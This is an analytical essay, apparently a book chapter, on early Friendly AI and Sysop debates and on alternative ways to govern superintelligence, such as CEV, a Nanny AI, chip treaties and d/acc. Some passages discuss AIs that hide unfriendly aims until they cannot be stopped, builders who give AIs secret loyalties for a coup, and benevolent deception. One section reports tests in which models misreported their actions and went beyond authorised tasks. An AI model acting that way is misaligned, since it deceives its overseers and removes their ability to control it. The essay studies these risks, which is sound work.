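In September 2000 Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could know how a superintelligence would turn out. Yudkowsky had written that he knew what went into humans, that it wasn't "sugar and spice", and that he would not bet the planet on them. "With the AI you only know what goes in at the beginning," Atkins replied. She compared the first version to the starting values of a set of unidentified, possibly chaotic equations. She said he could hardly call a superintelligence solid when he had only theory, good intentions and optimism.

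Yudkowsky was right that humans have a bad record with power, but a superintelligence would have no record to judge. *Creating Friendly AI* proposes two ways to learn more about an AI before it is too late to correct it. In "wisdom tournaments", the programmers would switch off half of the AI's mind, feed it false information and plant bugs in its code, then see whether it still made the right moral decisions. They would also make the AI pause if it began to improve itself too quickly. If a primitive system normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop after 50,000 unreviewed improvements and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would shut down. Yudkowsky thought a more mature AI would pause only if it agreed with the reasons, and that nobody could justify making it wait for ever.

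Such tests are better at catching blunders than deceit, and Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. Suppose 100 projects each build an AI, of which 60 are Friendly, 30 have faults they don't hide, and 10 will behave well until nobody can stop them. A test that catches 27 of the 30 faulty AIs lets 73 AIs through, and 82% of those are Friendly. A test that catches all 30 raises the figure to 86%. More tests of behaviour would not help, because the 10 deceivers would pass them too. To catch the deceivers, the builders would have to understand what was going on inside the machine.

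### Circularity and drift

In December 2001 Brian Atkins assured the SL4 list that a mind that stayed Friendly would not choose to develop into something "not worth the risks". Bone replied, "IMO, that appears tautological." He was right about that sentence. If choosing well is part of what "Friendly" means, a Friendly AI will choose well by definition, but this gives nobody a reason to think that a particular machine is Friendly.

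Yudkowsky had a better argument, which he insisted was not circular. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he didn't because he cared about people and could see that they would get hurt. A Friendly AI with full access to its own code would refuse to make itself unfriendly for the same reason. This is a substantive prediction about how minds treat their own aims, but it applies equally to the machine that makes smiley faces, which would refuse to become Friendly because there would then be fewer faces. The argument explains why an AI that starts out Friendly might stay that way, but not how to make one. Yudkowsky accepted that it was a separate question whether people could know that an AI's developing philosophy was Friendly.

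A benevolent controller could still malfunction, just as Gandhi's love of humanity would not have protected him from a stroke. Jim Fehlinger worried that, because "forever is such a long time", the Sysop might mutate in some unforeseen way or "get a little dotty", and eventually need correction.

Keeping many copies of the Sysop's aims would protect them from random damage, but probably not from a persuasive, unsound argument. Suppose the Sysop keeps 101 copies and regularly repairs any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks, the chance that 51 or more are damaged together is less than one in 10¹²⁰. The Sysop could run such checks for trillions of years with little risk from random damage. But copies that reason in the same way do not make independent mistakes. If an unsound argument persuades one copy, it will probably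 persuade the other hundred, and a majority vote will then confirm the error. A Sysop that kept learning forever would encounter a great many arguments, so it would have many chances to make such an error.

### Whose wishes should count?

Bone doubted that anyone could define a "most perfect universe" to everybody's satisfaction, and thought that even "safe" was a subjective judgement. In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to work out whose judgement the AI should follow.

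Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the truth, and extends the idea to everybody. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had matured further in one another's company and were closer to our own ideals. The AI would try to predict these wishes and act where the wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it should fail visibly and safely.

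The programmers would get no more say than anyone else. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He would not want them to write their own moral code into it, so he should not write in his. This is a fair test, and it gives him a reply to people who called the project arrogant. But he admitted that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the builders would still have some influence because they have to define what it means for humanity to want something.

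Samantha Atkins asked whether a few unusually wise people might have a better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could learn what "wiser" meant only from what people judged to be wise. If the programmers chose the leaders by their own criteria, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

The new plan gave up the absolute protection the Sysop had promised its citizens. Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the slightest touch without consent, but that he was no longer sure. He now left people's rights to their extrapolated wishes, even though 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish and might agree that anyone with computing power could do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. None of the six billion people with a say would lose by such a rule, except those who cared about fairness.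 The process could therefore legalise the prisons that had made Yudkowsky want a Sysop. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky's safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could have the power to stop the AI, but not to direct it. But Yudkowsky pointed out that an American of 1800 would find much of America in 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge shocked by something in the future would therefore have trouble telling whether it was a disaster or an improvement. Once the judge said yes, the AI would start work and nobody could stop it.

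The plan also depends on people's wishes converging. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge to settle many disputes. He also thought that hatreds would cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians might each want to harm the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wished everybody well, would add up. But *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Some disagreements might also persist even with more facts, as Worley knowingly preferred freedom to safety.

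*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some benevolent deception. People could then not rely on what such a controller told them about itself.

### Politics and the builders

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought these plans ignored politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected any regulations Congress adopted to be completely unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

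Hibbard also thought that researchers would not decide the aims of the most powerful AIs, which would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than on researchers' $5,000 machines. Companies would direct their AIs to make profits, and governments would direct theirs to gain political and military power. The Singularity Institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so these organisations could interpret them however they liked. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, and an agency to monitor its development.

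In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) accepted that the new plan had removed the undefined terms, but thought it still neglected politics. He expected the American government to take over the project of any small group that came close to building true AI, and to threaten its members with prison if they continued or published. He cited the computer scientist George Davida, who by Hibbard's account was treated this way after applying to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard also asked what would happen if people's wishes failed to converge and the AI shut itself down as planned. Other groups would still be free to build a superintelligence without any such precaution, which is a serious gap in the plan.

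Hibbard's own proposal was an AI that learned to produce long-term human happiness. Such an AI needs some way to measure its success. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects this objection with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. Hibbard thought the smiley-face example assumed a superintelligence too stupid to tell a person from a drawing. But the AI could know the difference and still not care about it.

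Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives a more precise version of his worry about powerful organisations. It describes how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to them, and so would no longer need human supporters. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skills in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

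An AI that served such a group would be neither corrupt nor mistaken, since it would do exactly what its builders wanted. In Yudkowsky's design, a Friendly AI would be useless for a coup because it would refuse any request from a programmer that it would refuse from anyone else. But everyone outside the project would have to know that the builders had made such an AI, and not one that was described the same way but secretly obeyed someone.

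Samantha Atkins complained about secrecy after Yudkowsky dropped a plan to develop AI as open source, and asked why he thought his small group didn't need outsiders to review its work. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Outsiders could audit a Sysop before its launch, but afterwards there would be no second supplier, because one system would control access to computing resources.

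### An error without rivals

Yudkowsky did not think that two AIs would be safer than one. He argued that groups of people are often more trustworthy than individuals because people make excuses for their own errors, which outsiders are less likely to accept. An AI that did not make excuses would not need an outsider to check it. He also said that adding a second AI would not make anything possible that couldn't be done with one.

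This may be true of self-deception, but outsiders also start from different assumptions and notice different things. If the controller's definition of a citizen left somebody out, any critics it simulated would probably start with the same definition. An independent power with a different definition might recognise the prisoners as people and be strong enough to help them.

If the controller had no rivals, its mistakes could also last forever. Suppose a society of independent powers goes badly wrong once a century on average, and its members take ten years on average to put things right. Suppose also that a single controller goes wrong only once in ten thousand years on average, but nobody can repair it. The table shows the average share of each period that people would spend under a failed arrangement.

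| Period from the start | Independent powers | Single controller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 9% | 37% |
| 100,000 years | 9% | 90% |

The controller is a hundred times less likely to fail in any given year, but after about two thousand years it has the worse average. If errors come from thinking rather than from the passing of time, a mind that ran a million times faster than ours could reach that point in less than a day.

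The comparison assumes that independent powers can always repair the damage. Yudkowsky's main fear was that they could not, because one aggressor might kill everybody. If their failures are as permanent as the controller's, the better arrangement is the one that fails less often, which might be the controller. The case for independent powers therefore requires most of their disasters to leave survivors who can learn from them.

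### Would it know when to stop?

Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that he expected a Friendly superintelligence to give up the role of Sysop, or never take it, if it saw that the role served no purpose. This answer makes sense if the world changes but the AI's judgement remains good.

It does not help if the AI's judgement is wrong. Suppose the Sysop greatly overestimates how many people would build torture chambers if it left them alone. Because it prevents all torture, it sees none each year, just as it would if nobody had wanted to torture anyone. It therefore could not tell from its results that its control was unnecessary.

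The Sysop could look for evidence elsewhere by questioning people, with their permission, or by freeing one small region and watching what happened. But if defence beats attack, the region might seal itself off, and the Sysop could not undo the experiment. A controller that overestimated the danger would have the most need to run the experiment, but it would be the least likely to do so because it would think the risk too great.

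Citizens who noticed that the Sysop had made a mistake could not count on persuading it, because it would assess their arguments with the same faulty judgement. Giving humans an off switch would solve this problem, but whoever held the switch could threaten to use it. Humans would then have the power to override the Sysop, and Yudkowsky did not trust humans with power.

### What present AI systems show

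Developers can now test these ideas on capable AIs, which nobody could do in 2001, and the results so far are not reassuring. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking with users.

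The model had still improved at finishing difficult jobs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A Sysop would need to do both, since it would have to pursue every hidden prisoner without ever exceeding its authority.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found related problems in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity tests, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, for instance because it believed the action was harmless. The Institute stressed that OpenAI's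 standard safeguards were not in use and that the model's behaviour might have depended partly on recognising the simulation.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards.

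These findings weaken one step in Yudkowsky's argument about corruption. He assumed that human failings would not appear in code unless somebody put them there. But developers do not write a current model's behaviour line by line. They train it on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it could pick up human habits, and then reward it for completing tasks, which could teach it to ignore limits that get in the way. OpenAI was still looking for the cause in late September, but under either explanation a machine can overstep its authority without having evolved in a tribe.

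The same findings are much weaker evidence about a future superintelligence. Its builders might use different methods, and a failure rate from one set of simulations would not apply to it. Better results would not show that it could be trusted either, because a model that behaves well while its developers can switch it off might behave differently once they can't. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because it still controlled the computers the model ran on.

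## Limited, temporary and dispersed control

Some people shared Yudkowsky's fears but did not want a machine that nobody could switch off as the solution. They proposed less intelligent guardians with limited terms, governments that control the supply of computer chips, and societies in which nobody has the final say. These arrangements differ in who controls computing, what the controllers may forbid, and how people could remove them.

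### From steward to nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the SL4 discussions, wanted experiments with modest AIs before anyone settled on a plan. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) described two main options, "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother".

The AI Buddha would rewrite itself until it was vastly superintelligent, and would try to increase happiness, growth and choice throughout the universe. If two beings' wishes conflicted, it would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth. Worley could therefore lose his computronium to somebody with a better use for it, which the Sysop would not allow.

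AI Big Brother, which Goertzel also called the Singularity Steward, would be only somewhat smarter than people and would try to keep human life much as it is. It would control much less than the Sysop, mostly leaving matter alone and watching people instead. But Goertzel imagined that it might scan brains around the world without consent, looking for plans to build molecular assemblers or self-improving AIs, and in extreme cases alter the brains of researchers who rebelled. Everyone else could live in small city-states with people who shared their tastes.

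Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha in 2004, but by 2011 he had moved reluctantly towards a guardian. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would also resist changing its own goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent, and would have to hand over control within 200 years.

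Goertzel thought that nobody could halt technology, that mass destruction was getting cheaper, and that human regulators could not keep up. He called the Nanny odious, but he thought government was also odious but necessary.

### What would make it hand over?

When its term ends, Goertzel's Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI, not to the people in its care. They would then have a new and stronger ruler, and would have to decide again whether to trust it.

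The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's other goals. The Nanny is meant to block technologies that could stop it from doing its job, and a more intelligent AI is the clearest example. And if 70% of people wanted the Nanny to stay in year 200, it would be instructed both to leave and to respect their wishes. Goertzel doesn't say which goal comes first. If the deadline came first, the Nanny might have to hand over to an unsafe successor because no safe one was ready.

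For that case, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for handing over control. If the chance of a relaunch at each deadline is 50%, the Nanny will rule for 400 years on average, and if it is 90%, for 2,000 years. The chance depends partly on the Nanny, because it decides which research is safe enough to allow. The abstract of a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, mentions a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

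All this assumes that the Nanny obeys its instructions. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel argues that power would not corrupt a machine, but the machine could still ruin the plan by mistake. One of the Nanny's goals would be to listen to people who thought it had misread its goals, but Goertzel admits that it might misread that one too. He answers "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

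A time limit works better when an outsider can enforce it. Roman dictators held office for up to six months, and for centuries they gave it up on time, while the Senate and the other magistrates remained in place. Julius Caesar had defeated his rivals' armies by the time he became dictator for life. Goertzel's earlier Steward would depend on humans for its survival, so they might make it leave by withholding something it needed. The Nanny would control robot factories and need much less from humans.

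Goertzel's case also requires the Nanny to be much easier to build than Friendly AI. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. The Nanny would not have to preserve its aims while making itself vastly more intelligent, which removes one of those problems. But it would need much of the insight into people's informed wishes that Yudkowsky's later plan required, because it would have to work out what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it.

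### Control through chips

Governments could control computing without any guardian AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Governments can keep chips from particular users because chips, unlike algorithms and data, can't simply be copied. They can also count chips and estimate how much computing they do. The data centres that train leading models use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

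Engineers have proposed several ways to build rules into the chips themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. If an answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. Other designs would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence.

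In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's records. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips.

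Yudkowsky's old institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would use such methods to prevent superintelligence. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at a realistic 40% of its top speed, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

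As of October 2026, no treaty of this kind is in force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but does not forbid such training.

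Fixed limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 5.5 × 10²¹ five years later. The unregistered cluster could then train it in ten days instead of five years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police because it can be done on a whiteboard.

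Nanotechnology would be a bigger problem for chip controls. By the figures in Yudkowsky's glossary, a one-cubic-centimetre nanocomputer would perform about as many operations per second as a million H100s. Inspectors couldn't spot it from the air, and making it wouldn't require ASML's lithography machines. Chip controls could delay the world that worried the Extropians, but they wouldn't work once it arrived.

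Such controls also give power to whoever can switch chips off. David Reber, Nvidia's head of security, argued in August 2025 that built-in off switches would create a dangerous weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. A government with the only key could also use it against its political opponents. But citizens can vote a government out and countries can leave a treaty, so people could replace these controllers more easily than a Sysop. The freedom to leave also makes the treaty fragile, because one powerful country could end it by leaving.

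### The EarthWeb

In September 2000 an Extropian called Alex Future Bokov defended a guardian made up mostly of people. His "EarthWeb", which shared its name with a novel by Marc Stiegler, would be a worldwide network for discussion and trade that he expected to evolve into an entity in its own right. He accepted that a superintelligence could do everything the EarthWeb could, but he thought the EarthWeb would be easier to achieve, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly good enough to prevent disaster.

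Yudkowsky replied that such a network could accumulate thousands of brilliant insights, but each one would still have to fit inside a single human mind. He thought enforcement was a greater weakness. The EarthWeb might find a way to protect the world and even invent the necessary technology, but it would still have to make sure people used the technology as planned.

Bokov answered that people would need a general-purpose "MatterOS" to control nanotechnology anyway, and that it could enforce decisions from markets and reputations as easily as decisions from an AI. Yudkowsky then questioned the quality of those decisions, arguing that the EarthWeb was "only as friendly as it is smart". He expected the first versions to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices, and thought the network could at most be a "way-station" to something more stable. Samantha Atkins objected that the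 EarthWeb could include software agents as well as people, and that something built from human minds would be more likely to understand human beings.

In Stiegler's novel the network uses idea futures, a scheme in which people bet on disputed claims and those who judge well gain more influence. Yudkowsky pointed out that prejudiced bettors lose their money only after several rounds of similar questions with clear answers, and nobody can repeat a question like whether an AI will be Friendly. He also mentioned a "payoff problem", which is that someone who correctly bets that an AI will kill everyone can't collect the winnings, so the price of that bet would be low even if most bettors expected that outcome. He suggested breaking such questions into smaller ones that people could settle, such as whether an AI would deceive its programmers in a particular test.

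The EarthWeb's decisions could change whenever prices and reputations changed, so people would not have to overthrow anybody to correct a mistake. But Bokov's description sets no limit on what people may forbid by consensus. If most of the money and reputation belonged to people who disliked uploads, MatterOS would enforce their restrictions on uploads. Rules that protected unpopular people would have to be part of MatterOS, and its designers would then have much of the power that the EarthWeb was supposed to spread among many people.

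### Disasters of every size

Sandberg's evolving society would have no MatterOS and no central authority. Individuals and groups would control their own computers, and others would restrain them only by developing countermeasures. In his August 2001 message, he called this a "selforganised critical state", a term from physics. The standard example is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Once its sides are steep enough, the next grain may move nothing or start an avalanche of almost any size.

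The comparison is less reassuring than Sandberg may have intended, because large avalanches still happen, though less often than small ones. Suppose a disaster that kills at least a million people happens once a century on average. If disasters a hundred times as large are a hundred times as rare, one that kills all eight billion people will happen about once in 800,000 years. If disasters a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare, it will happen about once in 9,000 years. Nobody knows which pattern would apply to societies of superintelligences, or whether it would stay the same.

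Sandberg could reply that societies, unlike sand, learn from avalanches and build barriers against them. People might also scatter so widely that no disaster could reach everyone. He challenged the assumptions that some technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that they must be kept in as few hands as possible. He admitted that his alternative was messy and hard to analyse, and fairly pointed out that this put it at a disadvantage against ideas as easy to state as the Sysop. But it also means that nobody can check in advance whether his society would survive.

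### Watchers that watch one another

The nanotechnology glossary credits its definition of nanarchy to Mark S. Miller, who later helped develop a more detailed decentralised plan. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for the Foresight Institute from about 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann oppose any attempt to build a perfect ruler. They treat civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, if imperfectly, because so much of it consists of voluntary dealings between people. They recommend adding many AIs with different owners and purposes to it, so that no single one can dominate.

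Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone able to give a breakthrough AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over the world. If so, its makers could release many copies to different parties instead of relying on one. This would spread power, but the copies might share a flaw, and a rival project might still launch an AI that tries to take over.

They also argue that civilisation has already survived superintelligences, since corporations and states can do far more than any individual. But corporations and states need people to cooperate, and people can resign, refuse orders or tell the newspapers. An AI with its own robots would need much less cooperation, so the fact that civilisation has survived so far is limited evidence that it could withstand such an AI.

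The paper adopts Drexler's idea of an "active shield" against nanotechnology, a network of machines that detect and stop attacks. The machines would also watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctioned. Their records would stay hidden from humans unless an event met criteria that everyone had agreed beforehand. As a precedent, the paper describes ThinThread, a surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency that kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

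Once in place, the shield would have "an effective monopoly of force". This makes the plan much more like the Sysop than its decentralised language suggests. The main differences are that no single mind would run the shield, its design would be public, and it would prevent aggression without helping people with everything else.

All the major powers would have to deploy the shield at the same time. If one could deploy it first, the others might fear an attack and strike before the shield was ready, even if nobody wanted war. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer. Yudkowsky avoided the problem only by assuming that one AI would get far enough ahead to act before anyone could respond.

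### Shares that people can sell

The paper also revives Drexler's Inheritance Day, but for a new reason. People benefit from civilisation because they have something to offer in exchange, and once machines surpass humans at everything, most people will have no skills anyone wants to buy. A tradeable share of unclaimed space resources would give them capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab such resources among the challenges that advanced AI could bring, which is a reason to settle ownership early.

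People given asteroids would have no experience managing them and might sell them for very little. Peterson and colleagues therefore suggest giving each person a small part of their share immediately and keeping the rest in trust for gradual release. They cite Poland's privatisation after communism, in which 27 million people received vouchers in competing investment funds. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to define equal shares of space, since people value different things. Two people can divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose, but this method becomes much more complicated when billions of people are dividing a universe.

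Owners would then decide what to do with most computing resources, rather than a guardian. They would still need somebody to enforce their titles, which is one of the active shield's functions. Free trade could also undo the dispersal. If people sold their shares to a few buyers, those buyers could eventually control most of the computing in the Solar System without attacking anyone.

### Permissions without an administrator

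Peterson and colleagues think none of this will work unless computers become much more secure. They favour capability-based security, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, and their book *Gaming the Future* (2022) makes it part of a wider programme for voluntary cooperation.

On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A game can therefore read that person's letters, even though it has no need to. In a capability system, a program can do only what its separate permissions, or "capabilities", allow. Each capability works like a key that opens one thing and can't be forged. The owner might give the game a key to its own saved scores and no others. A program that holds a key can lend it to another program, and can revoke the loan later if this was arranged beforehand.

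Such a system doesn't need an account like Unix's root. The owner of a large computer could give each tenant the keys to a separate part of its memory and keep no master key. A kernel would still have to prevent the keys from being forged, but it could be small and simple. Mathematicians have proved important security properties of seL4, a kernel of this type. It also survived an organised attack by security experts, which no other software had done, according to the paper. Peterson and colleagues stress that such proofs hold however intelligent the attacker is. But a superintelligence might still trick the person who holds a key.

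The proofs hold only if the hardware works as its designers describe. A manufacturer, or a government that can give it secret orders, could build in a trap door that no proof about the software would reveal. The off switches in some proposals for chip control would be trap doors required by law. Peterson and colleagues describe a more trustworthy processor with a public design and a different random layout on each chip, but it would run at least ten times slower. They doubt anyone would buy it, since even a 3% loss of speed usually puts customers off.

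On blockchains such as Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat the same calculation, and a dishonest minority can't change the result. In 2016 a thief exploited a bug in a program on Ethereum and took about $60 million worth of its currency. Most participants then adopted new software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues consider this a terrible precedent, because the founding principle was that nobody could override the code. But the reversal also shows that a system with no ruler can correct a serious mistake, and anyone who disagreed could keep running the old version.

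By the paper's estimates, this protection makes Ethereum at least ten thousand times as expensive as the slow random-layout processor for the same work, and at least 100,000 times as expensive as an ordinary chip. Ethereum could keep a register of who owns which asteroid, but running a mind on it would be very wasteful.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, proposes a programme he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. People would speed up the development of protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving anyone power over everybody else. Nobody would control access to computing, and people could replace each defence separately when a better one appeared.

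In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains when this could work. His term "recipes for ruin" refers to cheap, simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. People can make such a recipe harmless by building defences first, as in Tabarrok's example of vaccines. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which almost no defence could stop. If one exists, the only protection may be to prevent people from discovering it, which requires somebody to have power over research.

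Nielsen adds that who controls a superintelligence matters less than how much power it confers. A doomsday cult could do enormous damage with an obedient one. Buterin's programme and Sandberg's society would spread capable AIs widely, so both would need defences against the AIs' owners as well as the AIs themselves.

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin proposed an emergency measure in case defences are not ready. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from all three of a group of international bodies. If the signatures stopped, the world would lose 90 to 99% of its computing power for a year or two. The same signatures would keep every machine running, so the bodies could not choose which computers to shut down, which makes the switch much less useful to a tyrant. An AI that depended on these computers would also need continuing human consent,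 unlike Goertzel's Nanny. However, any one body could cause a worldwide shutdown by refusing to sign, and a superintelligence might persuade or coerce all three to keep signing.

### An aggressor and a sealed prison

Yudkowsky wanted a Sysop to deal with two dangers: an AI that attacks everyone else, and a sealed community that tortures its members. The table shows roughly how each arrangement would deal with them if it worked as its supporters hope.

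| Arrangement | An aggressor AI | A sealed prison | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Stops it | Frees the prisoners | Any defence against the Sysop |
| AI Buddha | Probably stops it | Frees them if this serves its aims | Guaranteed rights |
| AI Nanny | Prevents anyone from building it | Can prevent the technology | Privacy, and superintelligence for up to 200 years |
| Chip treaty | Delays it | Makes large prisons difficult for now | Large private computers and some research |
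| EarthWeb with MatterOS | Stops it if people decide in time | Frees them if the consensus favours inspection | Protection from the majority |
| Evolving society | Fights it | Usually doesn't notice | Safety from large disasters |
| Active shield and secure software | Stops it if the shield is ready | Depends on the agreed criteria | The power to opt out of the shield |
| Defensive acceleration | Stops it if defence is strong enough | Leaves it alone | The means to break in |

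Most of these arrangements offer some defence against the aggressor because an attack has to leave the attacker's own computers, where defenders can see it, resist it and learn from it. Above all, defenders need time. One reader of Goertzel's article objected that rivals would build their own AIs while he was still working on his Nanny, and the same could happen during negotiations over a treaty or a shield. Secure software could help before any of the larger schemes were ready, and nobody would need permission to install it, but it would not stop an aggressor with better weapons.

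The sealed prison is harder to deal with because nothing has to come out of it. Sandberg's society develops countermeasures after disasters that people notice, but the prisoners' neighbours might notice nothing. In an EarthWeb, the prisoners would have no money to bet and no reputation. Outsiders who cared about them could campaign for MatterOS to search private computers, but it would have to search everyone's, as the Sysop would. The active shield could include torture among its agreed criteria. Its machines would still have to look inside every computer and recognise suffering there, but humans would see the results only if a machine found something, which protects privacy better than ordinary surveillance.

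Better security could make things worse for minds imprisoned on a computer. A kernel that keeps out every attacker, however intelligent, would also keep out anyone trying to rescue them. A program in a capability system starts with only the permissions its creator gives it, so a jailer could create minds with no way to send a message. Defensive acceleration would also make rescue harder, unless its supporters made an exception for rescuers, which attackers would then try to exploit.

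The chip treaty works surprisingly well against digital prisons while chips remain scarce. If a human brain carries out 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Yudkowsky assumed, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could run one human mind at about a sixth of normal speed. Holding a million prisoners would require data centres that inspectors already visited. But the inspectors would be looking for forbidden training runs rather than victims, and a more efficient program might run a mind that can suffer on far less hardware. The Nanny could prevent digital prisons altogether by forbidding uploads and artificial minds, but then nobody else could become an upload either.

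If people can run digital minds freely, reliably freeing any held prisoner in secret requires the Sysop's power to search every computer and overcome every defence. Spreading that power among many watchers, or requiring its holders to renew it every week, would make it easier to correct, but a majority of the watchers could still misuse it.

A weaker safeguard might work without a search. The few companies that make advanced chips could design them to issue every new mind a key for calling outside help, which its creator couldn't remove. The mind would decide when to use the key, so nobody would have to read its thoughts or define suffering. But a creator who wanted to hold a mind captive could build it so that it never wanted to call for help, or run it inside a larger program so that the chip never registered it as a separate mind and never issued the key.
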